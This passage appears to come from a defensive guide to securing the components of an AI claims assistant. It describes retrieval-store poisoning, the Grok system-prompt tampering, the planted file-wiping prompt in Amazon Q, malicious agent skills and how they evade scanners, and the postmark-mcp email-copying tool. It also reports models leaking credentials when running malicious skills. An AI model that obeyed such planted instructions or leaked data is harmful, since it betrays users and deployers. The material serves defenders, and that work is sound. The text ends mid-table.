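In a record of where generated data came from, the model's instructions matter as much as its version. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher prompted to love dolphins and the neutral teacher were the same model with different system prompts. A record that gave only the model's name would not have distinguished their outputs.

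The insurer should also check whether the model that wrote the data and the one it plans to train come from the same original model. The evidence for subliminal learning is strongest in that case, so it would be safer to use a different model or human-written text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises preferring real data to generated data, though its reason is that generated data can introduce bias.

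### Controlling what enters a retrieval store

Anyone who can add a document to the retrieval data can directly influence the model's answers. The retrieval software cuts documents into passages and picks the ones closest to the user's question, and the model treats those passages as evidence. Subliminal learning isn't the concern here, because the model doesn't train on retrieval data.

In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested poisoning on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With five false passages added per question, the system gave the attacker's figure for 33 of 150 questions. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly confident answers fell by only 4.3 points, so a surveyor couldn't have recognised the wrong answers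 by their tone.

Most proposed defences try to spot a bad passage after it has entered the store. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks that need only one document, evaluates five defences, all of which act at that stage. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that any check that looks only at a text's wording has a basic weakness, because the attacker chose the wording.

Late checks can also make a system much less useful. One defence in He's thesis compared each answer with the evidence it cited. Every configuration that included this check refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean data fell by up to 74 percentage points. Another defence used only passages from documents whose hashes were on an approved list. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in its main configuration, but a variant of the system lost 32 points, so the result depends on the set-up. The thesis tested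 only one system with one model.

An approved list shows only which documents someone has registered, so it will admit a false document that is on the list and block a genuine amendment that nobody has registered. The important control is therefore who can add to the store.

At the insurer, only one program should be able to write to the retrieval store. Staff submit documents to that program, which accepts them only after they have passed through quarantine. The assistant should have no write access. If it could save emails or its own replies there, any customer could add material to the store by emailing the claims mailbox.

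Each passage also needs a label that stays with it after the software splits the document. The label should give the source, the document's hash, the publication date, the admission date and the period for which the text applies. Insurers need the last field because a claim for a burst pipe in 2024 depends on the policy wording in force at the time. They have to keep the old wording and stop the assistant from applying it to a new claim. The labels also let the assistant name the document and edition it used for each answer, as He recommends for building rules.

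### Taking one source out again

The insurer will eventually have to remove a source because it turns out to be wrong or malicious, or its licence ends. If every passage has a label, a simple search will find the passages from that source, but it is harder to find everything the software derived from them.

In He's experiment, the system built a map of people, things and rules from its documents and wrote a short description of each, without recording which document the description came from. The defence withheld the passages of a genuine amendment because it wasn't on the approved list, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that He could measure. Text from a poisoned document could reach the model in the same way after the document was removed.

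*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that most tools for tracing poison identify whole passages or documents, so operators either remove too much and lose useful text or remove too little and leave some poison behind. For a small store like the insurer's, removing too much is better, because staff can restore good documents later.

The safest method is to rebuild the whole store from the originals without the bad source. This also removes any summaries, descriptions and saved answers that came from that source. Staff should then confirm that its content has gone by asking questions that only it could answer. They should also add its hashes to the blocked list. If the assistant logs which passages it used for each reply, staff can also find the customers who received an answer based on the removed source.

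### The insurer's data feed

The feed is still in quarantine because the vendor has withheld its sources. Suppose the insurer makes disclosure a condition of renewing the contract, and the vendor agrees, with one exception, to label each record with its source. The feed turns out to have three parts, which the insurer now lists as separate components.

| Part of the feed | Source | Insurer's check | Result |
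|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | The courts' own websites | Compare every ruling with the court's published text | Origin confirmed |
| Repair prices, first set | A named panel of garages | Compare prices with repair invoices the insurer has paid | Origin declared; prices plausible |
| Repair prices, second set | Another data company, which the vendor won't name | Compare prices with the same invoices | **Unresolved** |

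The second set of prices stays in quarantine, even though it may be accurate, because the invoices can only show that past prices were reasonable and nobody at the insurer knows who will set future prices. The other two parts can go forward for approval.

After approval, each daily delivery still goes through quarantine as a separate batch, where a program runs these checks:

- Every record has a date and comes from a source on the approved list.
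- Each price record contains only a part code, a price and a date. The program rejects any other text, which also leaves very little room for instructions aimed at the model.
- No price has moved by more than 5% since the previous day or 15% since the previous month, unless a member of staff has confirmed it.
- The assistant still answers a fixed set of test questions correctly when it uses the new batch.

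NSA suggests that a gradual change in data usually reflects ordinary drift, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can also change data slowly. A price that rises by 1% a day never breaks the daily limit but is 35% higher after 30 days. The monthly comparison would stop it after about two weeks.

A batch that passes replaces the previous one in a single step, and if it fails, the assistant keeps using yesterday's data while someone investigates. Repair prices that are a day old do little harm, but the insurer should set a limit, perhaps a week, after which the assistant stops quoting prices and passes those claims to a person.

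## Checking prompts, instruction files and skills

The insurer's system prompt is a page of ordinary English in a configuration file, and anyone who can open the file can change it in seconds. The model receives the prompt with every input, so one edited line can change every answer as soon as somebody saves it, even though the prompt looks like a setting such as a time-out or a font size. A change to the prompt needs a colleague's review and a set of passing tests, just as a change to code with that much influence normally does.

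### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025, people who asked it about sports, software or a picture of scenery got a brief answer followed by a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI explained the cause in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said had been "circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat points out that xAI named nobody and gave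 no technical detail about how the change got through.

Almost any set of ordinary test questions would have exposed the fault, because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. But someone can bypass a review process and the tests in it, so the live system also has to reject any prompt that hasn't passed review.

A similar problem had come up three months earlier, in February, when Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's prompt contained a new line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Because users could read the prompt, several noticed the line, but only after it had gone live. Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, said the company had reverted the line at once, and argued that the system was working as it should.

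In July, publishing the prompts didn't help. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced a run of extremist posts to an update on 7 July in code that feeds into Grok. KEYT, a local television station, reports that the update was active for 16 hours. xAI blamed several lines of instructions, one of which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating this.

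The file that people review can therefore differ from the text the model receives. A deployer can guard against this by hashing the fully assembled standing instructions just before the model receives them and comparing the result with the approved hash.

### The malicious prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension to the code editor VS Code. In July 2025 a hacker added a malicious prompt to the extension, and Amazon released the altered version to users. The prompt told an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

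Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave its own account in AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) and a companion bulletin. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* adds dates from GitHub's public records. Together they give this sequence:

1. The attacker obtained an access token. AWS (2025) explains in the companion bulletin that its build service could automatically run a change proposed by a stranger, and that code in such a change could read the token from the machine's memory.
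2. The token carried more permissions than it needed, so the attacker could write to the extension's repository. On 13 July the attacker saved the prompt there in a file that looked like a backup.
3. Twenty minutes later, the attacker altered the script that packages the extension so that it would fetch this file. The script did so only in production builds, so test builds looked normal.
4. On 17 July AWS released version 1.84.0 with the malicious code inside.
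5. On 18 July AWS staff removed the alteration. Three people reviewed that fix, which Zenity Labs says was unusual for the project. Version 1.85.0 followed a few hours later.

The planted code was meant to start the user's own copy of Q, give it the prompt as a task, and let it use every tool without asking. By all three accounts, the attempt to wipe computers failed, but they differ on how far it got and why. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing and that no customer's systems changed. *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, says the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. According to SC Media, the hacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, as a warning.

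The hacker's story of how the attack began is harder to confirm. In remarks that Zenity Labs quotes from 404 Media, the hacker said they had proposed a change in late June from an account with no access and been given administrator credentials. Zenity Labs found no June activity from the account that planted the code, though the hacker could have used a different account.

A customer's own prompt tests couldn't have caught this, because the prompt was hidden in a program and not in a file the customer thought of as a prompt. A three-day cooldown before installing new releases would have avoided version 1.84.0, which was the newest release for only about 31 hours. Reading a comparison of the two releases' source code would also have revealed the altered packaging script. AWS later published the hash of the bad version, so a customer with a good inventory can find any copies still installed.

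AWS now advises against automatically building changes from untrusted contributors. After outside researchers demonstrated a similar weakness, AWS (2026) audited all its open-source repositories and said it had found no sign that another attacker had used it.

### A procedure for changing a prompt

A deployer can adapt the routine that programmers already follow for code.

1. **Store it in version control.** This software keeps every saved version with its author, date and reason. The live system should load its prompt from there and nowhere else.
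2. **Hash each version.** The hash goes into the inventory, and the live system checks it before using the text.
3. **Show the difference.** The reviewer sees the added and removed words side by side, then reads the whole prompt, because a new line can contradict an old one further down.
4. **Test before and after.** The same cases run on the old prompt and the new one, with the same model version and settings.
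5. **Start with a few users.** Real customers will ask things that the test set doesn't cover.
6. **Keep the old version ready.** One person should be able to restore it within minutes. It already has approval, although it needs a fresh test if the model has changed in the meantime.

Results in the fourth step can change even when the prompt does not, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Running the old prompt twice shows how many results change without any edit. If 12 of 500 cases change, a new prompt that alters 10 may have had no effect. Important cases should have several runs each.

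Testing a prompt this way takes time more than money. At 20 seconds a case, 500 cases run unattended in less than three hours. Writing the cases takes longer, but the insurer can reuse the closed claims from its quarantine tests. It should hold some of them back from the people editing the prompt, who will otherwise eventually fit it to the cases they can see if they keep editing until it passes.

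### A one-line change at the insurer

The claims manager has replaced the pasted half of the insurer's prompt with a passage written from scratch, so the inventory now lists an author for every line. The rewritten prompt has passed its tests and is in use.

A month later, the manager wants the assistant to refer fewer claims to staff. The manager proposes changing the prompt from "Pass any claim with a disputed fact to a claims handler" to "Pass a claim to a claims handler if you cannot settle a disputed fact."

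The test set has 500 closed claims, including 60 in which a person had to settle a dispute. It also has 40 documents with planted instructions. The insurer sets its limits before anyone runs the tests.

| Test | Limit | Current line | Proposed line | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, of 500 | At least 425 | 430 | 436 | 433 |
| Disputed claims passed to a person, of 60 | All 60 | 60 | 49 | 60 |
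| Planted instructions obeyed, of 40 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurer rejects the proposed line even though it scores higher overall. The line corrected 24 replies, mostly needless referrals, but spoiled 18. In 11 of those 18, the assistant settled a dispute that it should have passed to a person, and a wrong promise to a customer costs the insurer far more than a needless referral. The overall gain of six replies is also weak evidence that the line helps. If the line were equally likely to help or harm each of the 42 replies that changed, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time.

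The manager's second attempt passes. It keeps the old line and adds an exception for claims where the only dispute is the date of the damage and a dated invoice settles it.

A prompt that mishandled 5% of disputed claims would still get a perfect score on 60 cases about one time in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Three claims handlers therefore use the new version for two weeks and read every draft before the assistant sends it, while their colleagues keep the old one.

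The insurer then files a record containing:

- the hashes of the old and new prompts, and the difference between them
- the name of the person who proposed the change, and the reason
- the hash of the model and the version of the test set
- the results of both attempts
- the approver's name, and the dates of the trial and the full release

Keeping the rejected attempt means that the next manager who thinks of the same wording can see what it did.

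### Instructions from strangers

AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, often take standing instructions from files that someone else wrote. For example, a software project may include an instruction file that a coding agent reads before starting work. The deployer can put this file through the same procedure as a system prompt, but the project's maintainers may change it with any update, so the agent should read a pinned copy.

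A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and description. The agent reads those first and loads the rest when a user's request seems to match. According to *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the programs that run skills typically present this text to the model as if the user had written it. As a result, a stranger's instructions carry the same authority as the user's own.

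Anyone can publish a skill in a public registry. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted 1.43 million public skills, nine times as many as three months earlier. Nearly 59% share a name with at least one other skill, so a name alone doesn't identify what somebody installed. Few state a version or list what they depend on. When users copy a skill into their own projects, the copy can also lose the address of the original, which makes its origin and later updates hard to trace.

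### How many skills are malicious

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first large study of public skills collected 98,380 and confirmed from their behaviour that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. These were not all independent cases, as *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 of them came from a single upload of skills impersonating brands such as Spotify and DocuSign.

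For *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, although the registries had not yet confirmed those findings.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large study | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
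| Snyk, as Guo and colleagues report | 3,984 on the ClawHub registry | 76 | 1.9% |
| Cisco, as Ou and colleagues report | All of ClawHub | More than 800 | About 20% |

The last row describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that flooded ClawHub with malicious skills. Its percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Wang and colleagues put ClawHub at more than 30,000 by March 2026, so the percentage probably refers to an earlier, smaller registry. The first two rows are minimums because the searches may have missed some malicious skills. Much higher figures, such as the 26% of marketplace skills that Guo and colleagues cite as having at least one security defect, also include careless work by honest people.

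Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% of them to two accounts. Most instructed the agent to install malware presented as a required program. Once someone had reported the two accounts, checking who published a skill would have stopped a large share of these attacks. This check would be less effective against new publishers, such as the one behind "DeepSeek-Claw", a deceptive skill that the European Union's cybersecurity service described in June 2026.

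### What scanners catch and miss

To compare scanners fairly, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept a generated skill only if a real coding agent carried out the harmful action in an isolated environment. They then ran 12 detection tools on the collection.

The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that relied on malicious code, but far fewer of those written as plain instructions to the agent. Tools designed for other purposes did worse. Scanners for software packages mainly check code and defences against prompt injection mainly check text, and combining them didn't solve the problem. One tool that caught many attacks also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

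Results depended heavily on which skills were tested. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, ranked near the top on skills found in public and near the bottom on the wider set. The share it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two. Most of the public samples came from one campaign, so a scanner could score well on them by recognising it. A buyer should ask a scanner's maker which attacks its advertised figure covers.

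Chen and colleagues show where the gaps lie for a scanner that reads a skill without running it. They tested theirs on 266 malicious skills that they had made, and these are some of the results:

| Type of attack | Samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outsider | 28 | 93% |
| Code concealed inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Prompt injection in plain language | 12 | 42% |
| Downloading and running a remote script | 29 | 28% |
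| Destroying files on the user's machine | 11 | 0% |

Some of these samples are very small, so the exact percentages mean little. The zero is easy to explain, though, because a command to delete a folder looks the same in a malicious skill as in an ordinary clean-up script. When Chen and colleagues ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, it flagged 1.75%, and the skills with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools. That run covered only the SKILL.md files, so it couldn't detect malicious code in the scripts.

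Newer detectors use a language model to judge whether a skill's actions fit its stated purpose. In a test of only 200 skills, Wang and colleagues' detector scored 93% on a measure that combines catching malicious skills with sparing good ones, and five existing tools scored 5 to 87 points lower. Ou and colleagues' detector uses a small model that can run on the deployer's own computer and takes about half a minute per skill. It scored 90.5% on Guo and colleagues' collection but 80.7% on malicious skills from real registries. Both teams tested their own detectors, and attackers can adapt. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) found that changes to wording alone let malicious skills avoid a blocking verdict in 36.5–100% of cases, depending on the method.

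The agent's own caution helps, but a deployer can't rely on it. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in an isolated environment containing fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models received different sets of skills, so their leak rates aren't directly comparable.

### Two reviews for one skill

Wang and colleagues describe a skill that claims to help engineers fix remote-access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and gives an upload address. A script then sends the bundle to that address. Each file looks reasonable on its own, since troubleshooting tools do collect and upload files, but together they steal the credentials.

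A skill needs separate reviews of its text and its scripts. Someone who knows the task reads the text in a view that exposes hidden characters and checks whether the task requires each instruction. A programmer reads the scripts and configuration files and lists every file they open, every address they contact and everything they install. The reviewers then compare this list with the skill's stated purpose. A skill for formatting letters, for example, has no reason to read a password file.

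The reviewers also have to trace the skill's dependencies. Jia and colleagues found that 60–78% of security-relevant dependencies on other skills came in only through an intermediate skill, so someone reading just the original skill wouldn't see them. The inventory therefore has to list every skill, package and outside service in the chain, and the whole set goes through quarantine together.

Suppose one of the insurer's programmers finds a public skill that turns scanned repair estimates into tables. The text reviewer finds nothing wrong with the instructions. The script reviewer notices that the skill sends each scan to an outside text-recognition service. This suits the skill's purpose and isn't malicious, but the scans contain customers' names and addresses, and the insurer has no contract with that service. The insurer rejects the skill, and the programmer writes a short script that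 does the same job on the insurer's own machines.

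## Checking tools and keeping them as they were approved

The insurer could replace the public skill with its own short script, but it still relies on an outside developer's program to read and send claims email. The developer can change the program or its tool definition after the first check, so the insurer has to record exactly what it approved and block anything that differs.

### How a tool reaches the model

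In MCP, the host is the application that people use, here the claims assistant. The server is the program that provides the tools, and it can run on the deployer's machine or the developer's. A part of the host called the client handles the connection to the server.

1. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, the text that the model works from, alongside the system prompt and the user's request.
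3. The model picks a tool and fills in its parameters, such as an address and a message. The client sends these to the server.
4. The server runs its code, which may contact another service, and returns a result. The host adds the result to the context.

The deployer trusts the server's developer at every step. In the first two steps, it trusts the tool definitions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that a tool's description is free text that the protocol doesn't validate, and that the notes on individual parameters can also influence the model. In the third step, the deployer trusts the server with whatever the model sends, which could include a customer's medical history. In the fourth, it trusts the code to match the tool's description, because a result such as "sent" doesn't show how many people received the message.

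A tool has up to three parts, and each can change without the others.

| Part | Who can change it | When the change takes effect | How a deployer can pin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The developer | When the client next fetches the list | Hash of the approved text |
| Code on the deployer's machine | The developer, through a new release | When someone installs the release | Hash of the package |
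| Remote service | Whoever runs the service | Immediately | Not possible from outside |

A local program usually contains its own definitions, but it could fetch them from the internet when it starts, so pinning the package doesn't always pin the definitions.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. In September 2025 a developer uploaded an MCP server called postmark-mcp to the npm registry. The server let an AI assistant send email through a Postmark account. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server of its own on npm.

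The security company Koi, which exposed the package, found that the developer had copied the code from a genuine Postmark project on GitHub. The first 15 versions did only what users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing message. Recipients can't see a BCC address, so the message looked normal to them, and the assistant received the usual report of success.

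The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The public learned of the copying about eight days later, when Koi published its report on 25 September, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed the next day. Koi describes tools that work safely for months before becoming malicious, but this one had been on npm for two days when the malicious version appeared.

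The number of victims is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 total downloads, and download counts can include repeat installations and automated copies, so the true figure may be much lower. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and sending him emails.

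A hash of the tool definition would not have caught this attack, because only the code changed. A seven-day cooldown would have ended too early, on 24 September, a day before Koi's report. But checking Postmark's own documentation would have shown that it didn't list the package, and comparing the last two versions would have shown the new line. A test with a dummy mail service would have recorded the extra recipient.

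### Poisoned definitions, later changes and name collisions

A poisoned tool definition contains instructions meant to steer the model rather than explain the tool. These might be instructions to choose this tool over a better one, or to include private information in a parameter. Because the host puts every available definition into the context, a poisoned definition can affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the poisoned one. A reviewer can check whether the model needs each sentence of a definition to use that tool. For example, a mention of email in a currency converter's description would fail this check.

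A developer can also wait until after approval to make a harmful change, which security researchers call a rug pull. The postmark-mcp developer did this by changing the code. Someone who runs a remote server can do it by changing a tool's definition, returning harmless text during the review and different text a week later. If the client accepts whatever the server returns, the change takes effect without anyone installing anything.

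A name collision happens when two servers offer tools with the same name, such as "search". The model may then call the wrong tool and send that tool's operator information meant for the other. Developers can easily cause a collision by accident, though an attacker may also do it deliberately. Model Context Protocol's draft page on tools calls for names to be unique only within a server. It recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name, and warns that a server's own name for itself may not be unique. The deployer should therefore assign the identifiers.

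### How often registry entries change

Anyone who approves tools needs to know how often they change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, using 120 copies saved from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. To detect changes, Bharti computed two hashes for each server in each copy, one of the whole entry and one of its description.

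On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If every change had affected a different server, about 73% of entries would have changed at least once in 89 days. Only 19.1% did, because many changes were to the same servers. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed. The 89-day figure is less certain than the 30-day figure of 11.9% because it depends on servers from the registry's early months.

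Re-checking only the servers that have changed before misses most of those whose descriptions, the text a registry scanner reads, change later. Bharti ranked servers on their past changes and re-checked the top 5%. This found only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% once new servers were included. Only 5% of servers had any earlier change to their description, so the ranking gave no information about the rest. It also couldn't include servers that joined later, and new servers change the most. In one group that Bharti followed throughout, whole entries changed about three times as often in the first week as in the tenth.

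Bharti recommends re-checking a tool's description whenever its hash changes, and checking the whole catalogue periodically. A deployer with 50 tools can hash all of them in seconds, so it has no reason to check only a sample.

The study didn't cover the definitions that servers send to models. A registry description is a separate summary of at most 100 characters, and a tool can change completely while its summary stays the same. Bharti runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers. The second version of the paper corrected five claims in the first. The data are public, so other researchers can check most of the results.

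### Re-approvals for 50 tools

With those limits in mind, an organisation with 50 tools would see roughly 65 changes in 89 days at a rate of 1.47% a day (50 × 89 × 0.0147). Those changes would be in only about 10 of the tools (50 × 0.191), so the number of re-approvals depends on how often the organisation accepts new versions.

| When it reviews changes | Re-approvals in 89 days | Time at 30 minutes each |
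|---|---|---|
| After every change | About 65 | 33 hours |
| Once a month | About 18 | 9 hours |
| Once, at the end | About 10 | 5 hours |

The monthly figure uses the 30-day rate, which gives about six changed tools in each of three rounds. The highest figure is probably too high for a company with well-established tools, because Bharti's daily rate includes newly listed servers. Some changes to an entry may also be only a new version number. For most organisations, a monthly round with an exception for security fixes seems a sensible start, and after a quarter they can replace these estimates with their own counts.

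Monthly reviews work only if the approved version stays in place between them. A pinned package allows this, but a remote server can change on any day, and its tool must then stay blocked until someone reviews it.

### A procedure for admitting a tool

1. **Verify the publisher.** As with a model, follow the link from the official website, here that of the company whose service the tool uses. Postmark tells customers to avoid any package in its name that its official documentation doesn't list.
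2. **Pin the package.** Include everything it depends on, and install it from the internal registry. Setup instructions often give a command with no version number, which can fetch a newer release than the one somebody reviewed.
3. **Hash the definitions.** Save the full definition of every tool, including the notes on its parameters, and have someone read the raw text, since a screen may hide part of what the model receives. Fetch the list through the same account that the assistant will use.
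4. **Quarantine anything new or changed.** Keep the tool out of the model's list until someone approves it.
5. **Grant the least access that works.** Give the server its own account with only the permissions that the task needs.
6. **Watch its connections.** List the addresses that the server has to reach, block the rest, and investigate every blocked attempt.

Before hashing tool definitions, the deployer should sort the tools by name and tidy the spacing in the same way every time, because a difference in order or spacing changes the hash even when the wording is the same. When Bharti first compared a scanner's stored hashes with the registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms, because one program had removed extra spaces before hashing and the other hadn't.

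The fourth step needs a gateway, a program that sits between the assistant and all its servers. *The First Malicious MCP Server Exfiltrated Data for Weeks* (Dumbris, 2026) describes an open-source one called MCPProxy. When an operator adds a server, MCPProxy records the server's tools but doesn't offer them to the model. The operator reads the tool definitions and then approves the server with a separate command. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a similar program that also compares tools with a saved baseline, so it covers tools that change later. This gateway blocks a call whenever one of its own checks fails to run.

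A gateway can also give the model the approved copy of each tool definition instead of the one the server returned. Altered definitions then never reach the model, although a call may fail if the server now requires different parameters.

Hiding a tool from the model doesn't stop its program from running. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) records a package called mcp-server-pg that collected user names and settings and sent them to an outside address as soon as somebody installed it. The gateway also has to start a local server to get the server's tool list. Installing the server and starting it both belong on an offline test machine in the quarantine area.

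Developers can attach hints called annotations to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or might delete it. According to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should assume the worst about a tool without annotations, but many servers omit them and clients differ in how strictly they apply the rule. A malicious developer can also label a destructive tool as harmless. A tool's permissions should therefore depend on what the task needs and what the tests showed, not on its annotations.

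Network limits are useful but can't stop every leak. The postmark-mcp package put an extra recipient in its ordinary request to Postmark, and Postmark's servers then delivered the copy. Restricting the package to Postmark's own address therefore probably wouldn't have blocked the copies, although Dumbris claims it would have. To notice them, a deployer would have had to check the contents of each request or the delivery log.

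### What the specification and the registry guarantee

The current MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, and some of its changes make tools easier to check. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server can no longer give different tool lists to different connections. It should also return the tools in the same order each time and state how long the client may reuse a list. Clients can ask to be notified when the list changes. Model Context Protocol's announcement (2026) adds that requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading its contents.

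These rules help with honest servers, but a malicious server can ignore them. Even an honest server may change its tools over time or show different ones to different accounts. The project's draft page on tools says that servers "should" send notices of changes, so a deployer can't treat the lack of a notice as proof that nothing has changed. The page lists no version, hash or signature among the fields of a tool definition. New rules on logging in require clients to check which login service they are using, but this doesn't establish who wrote the server's code.

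The specification also relies on people to approve what tools do. The November 2025 version required hosts to get a user's explicit consent before calling any tool, and Model Context Protocol (2025) described tools as "arbitrary code execution". But TechInformed reports that, according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce these principles, so enforcement depends on how developers build each application. People who see the same request hundreds of times a day may approve it without reading it, and Shen and colleagues list this consent fatigue as a threat.

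In May 2026, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warned of gaps that need attention before anyone can use MCP with confidence in security-critical systems. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Akamai believes the July version of the protocol leaves more security decisions to server developers and operators than before.

The official registry provides some evidence of who controls an entry. Bharti says that each server's name begins with either a GitHub account or a web domain, and that the registry ties the name to whoever controls that account or domain. About 72% of names use a GitHub account. An outsider can't publish under a company's verified domain, but anyone can publish a tool for that company's service under their own account. The entry doesn't contain the live tool list, so it can't show what the model will receive.

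Bharti counted 778 cases in which an entry disappeared and later returned, and in 43 of them its contents had changed. Most were probably brief technical faults, but Bharti couldn't tell whether any server had changed owners. A deployer should compare hashes before trusting a returning entry.

### Remote services that nobody outside can pin

If a tool's developer replaces the code on its own server, the hash of the tool's definition will still match. A local package has the same weakness if it passes data to an outside service, because the customer can pin the package but not the service.

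Weekly test calls to the service, like those for a rented model, may reveal a fault or an unannounced change. But they can't show whether the service secretly keeps the data it receives, because it can do so and still return correct answers.

A customer can sometimes expose a leak by sending through the service a record of an invented person whose email address appears nowhere else. If a stranger later writes to that address, somebody has passed the data on. The warning comes after the leak, and only if the person who has the data uses the address.

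The remaining protection is to limit what the service receives and what it can do. The customer can remove names and account numbers before each call, and issue a login that covers only one task and that the customer can cancel immediately. A contract can require notice of changes and name every other company that handles the data. For sensitive work, a tool that can run entirely on the customer's own machines is safer, even if it has fewer features.

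### The insurer's email tool

The email tool runs on the insurer's computers and sends messages through the insurer's mail server, so no outside service has to handle them. Suppose the quarantine tests produce these results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Publisher | The developer's website links to the download page, and the registry entry uses the same web domain |
| Package | One release pinned, along with everything it depends on |
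| Definitions | Five tools: read, search, send, forward and delete; nothing unrelated in their descriptions |
| Recipients | 200 test messages, each sent only to the address that the assistant gave |
| Connections | The dummy mail server, and repeated attempts to reach a statistics service run by the developer |

The statistics service might only count how many messages customers send, but the insurer can't see what happens to the data, so its engineers turn the feature off and block the service's address. The assistant needs to read and send mail, so the gateway offers it the tools for those two tasks and hides the other three. The gateway also adds "claims-mail" to the two tools' names, in case another server later offers a tool called "send".

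The insurer gives the program an account that can open only the claims mailbox. The insurer's mail server also refuses any message to an address that doesn't appear on the claim, including in the BCC field. If a later version of the program behaved like postmark-mcp, the server would reject the message and record the extra address. The rule is less convenient for staff, who have to add a new garage or solicitor to the claim before the assistant can write to them.

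Two months later, the developer publishes a new release. In quarantine, the hash of the "send" definition no longer matches the approved one. The old description was "Sends an email to the given address." The new one adds, "Include earlier correspondence so that the recipient has the full background." The developer probably meant to be helpful, but the assistant might now send a customer's medical letters to a repair garage. The reviewer rejects the new definition, and the assistant keeps using the old release.

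That decision would be harder if the release also fixed a security hole. The insurer could then install the new code while the gateway kept giving the model the old description. Both versions would have to take the same parameters, and the insurer would have to test the combination first, because the developer has probably never tried it.

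## Who approves what, and how approvals are kept separate

The insurer could reject the new description of "send" because somebody had approved the old one separately. If it had instead approved "the claims assistant" as a whole in a single meeting, the minutes would record that six people agreed, but not whether any of them had read the tool definitions. The security specialist might have left the prompt to the claims manager, who assumed the specialist had checked it. The developer's new description could then have gone into use under the old approval, because the system's name had not changed.

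Separate approvals avoid both problems. For each one, a named, authorised person records a decision that the organisation may use one exact version of a component for a stated purpose.

### One decision for each component

The insurer's head of information security authorises every release from quarantine. Because one person can't judge claims wording, licences and program code equally well, each component also needs the agreement of someone who understands its content. The table shows one way to divide the work.

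| Component | Who proposes | Who approves, with the head of information security | On what evidence | For how long | What voids the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
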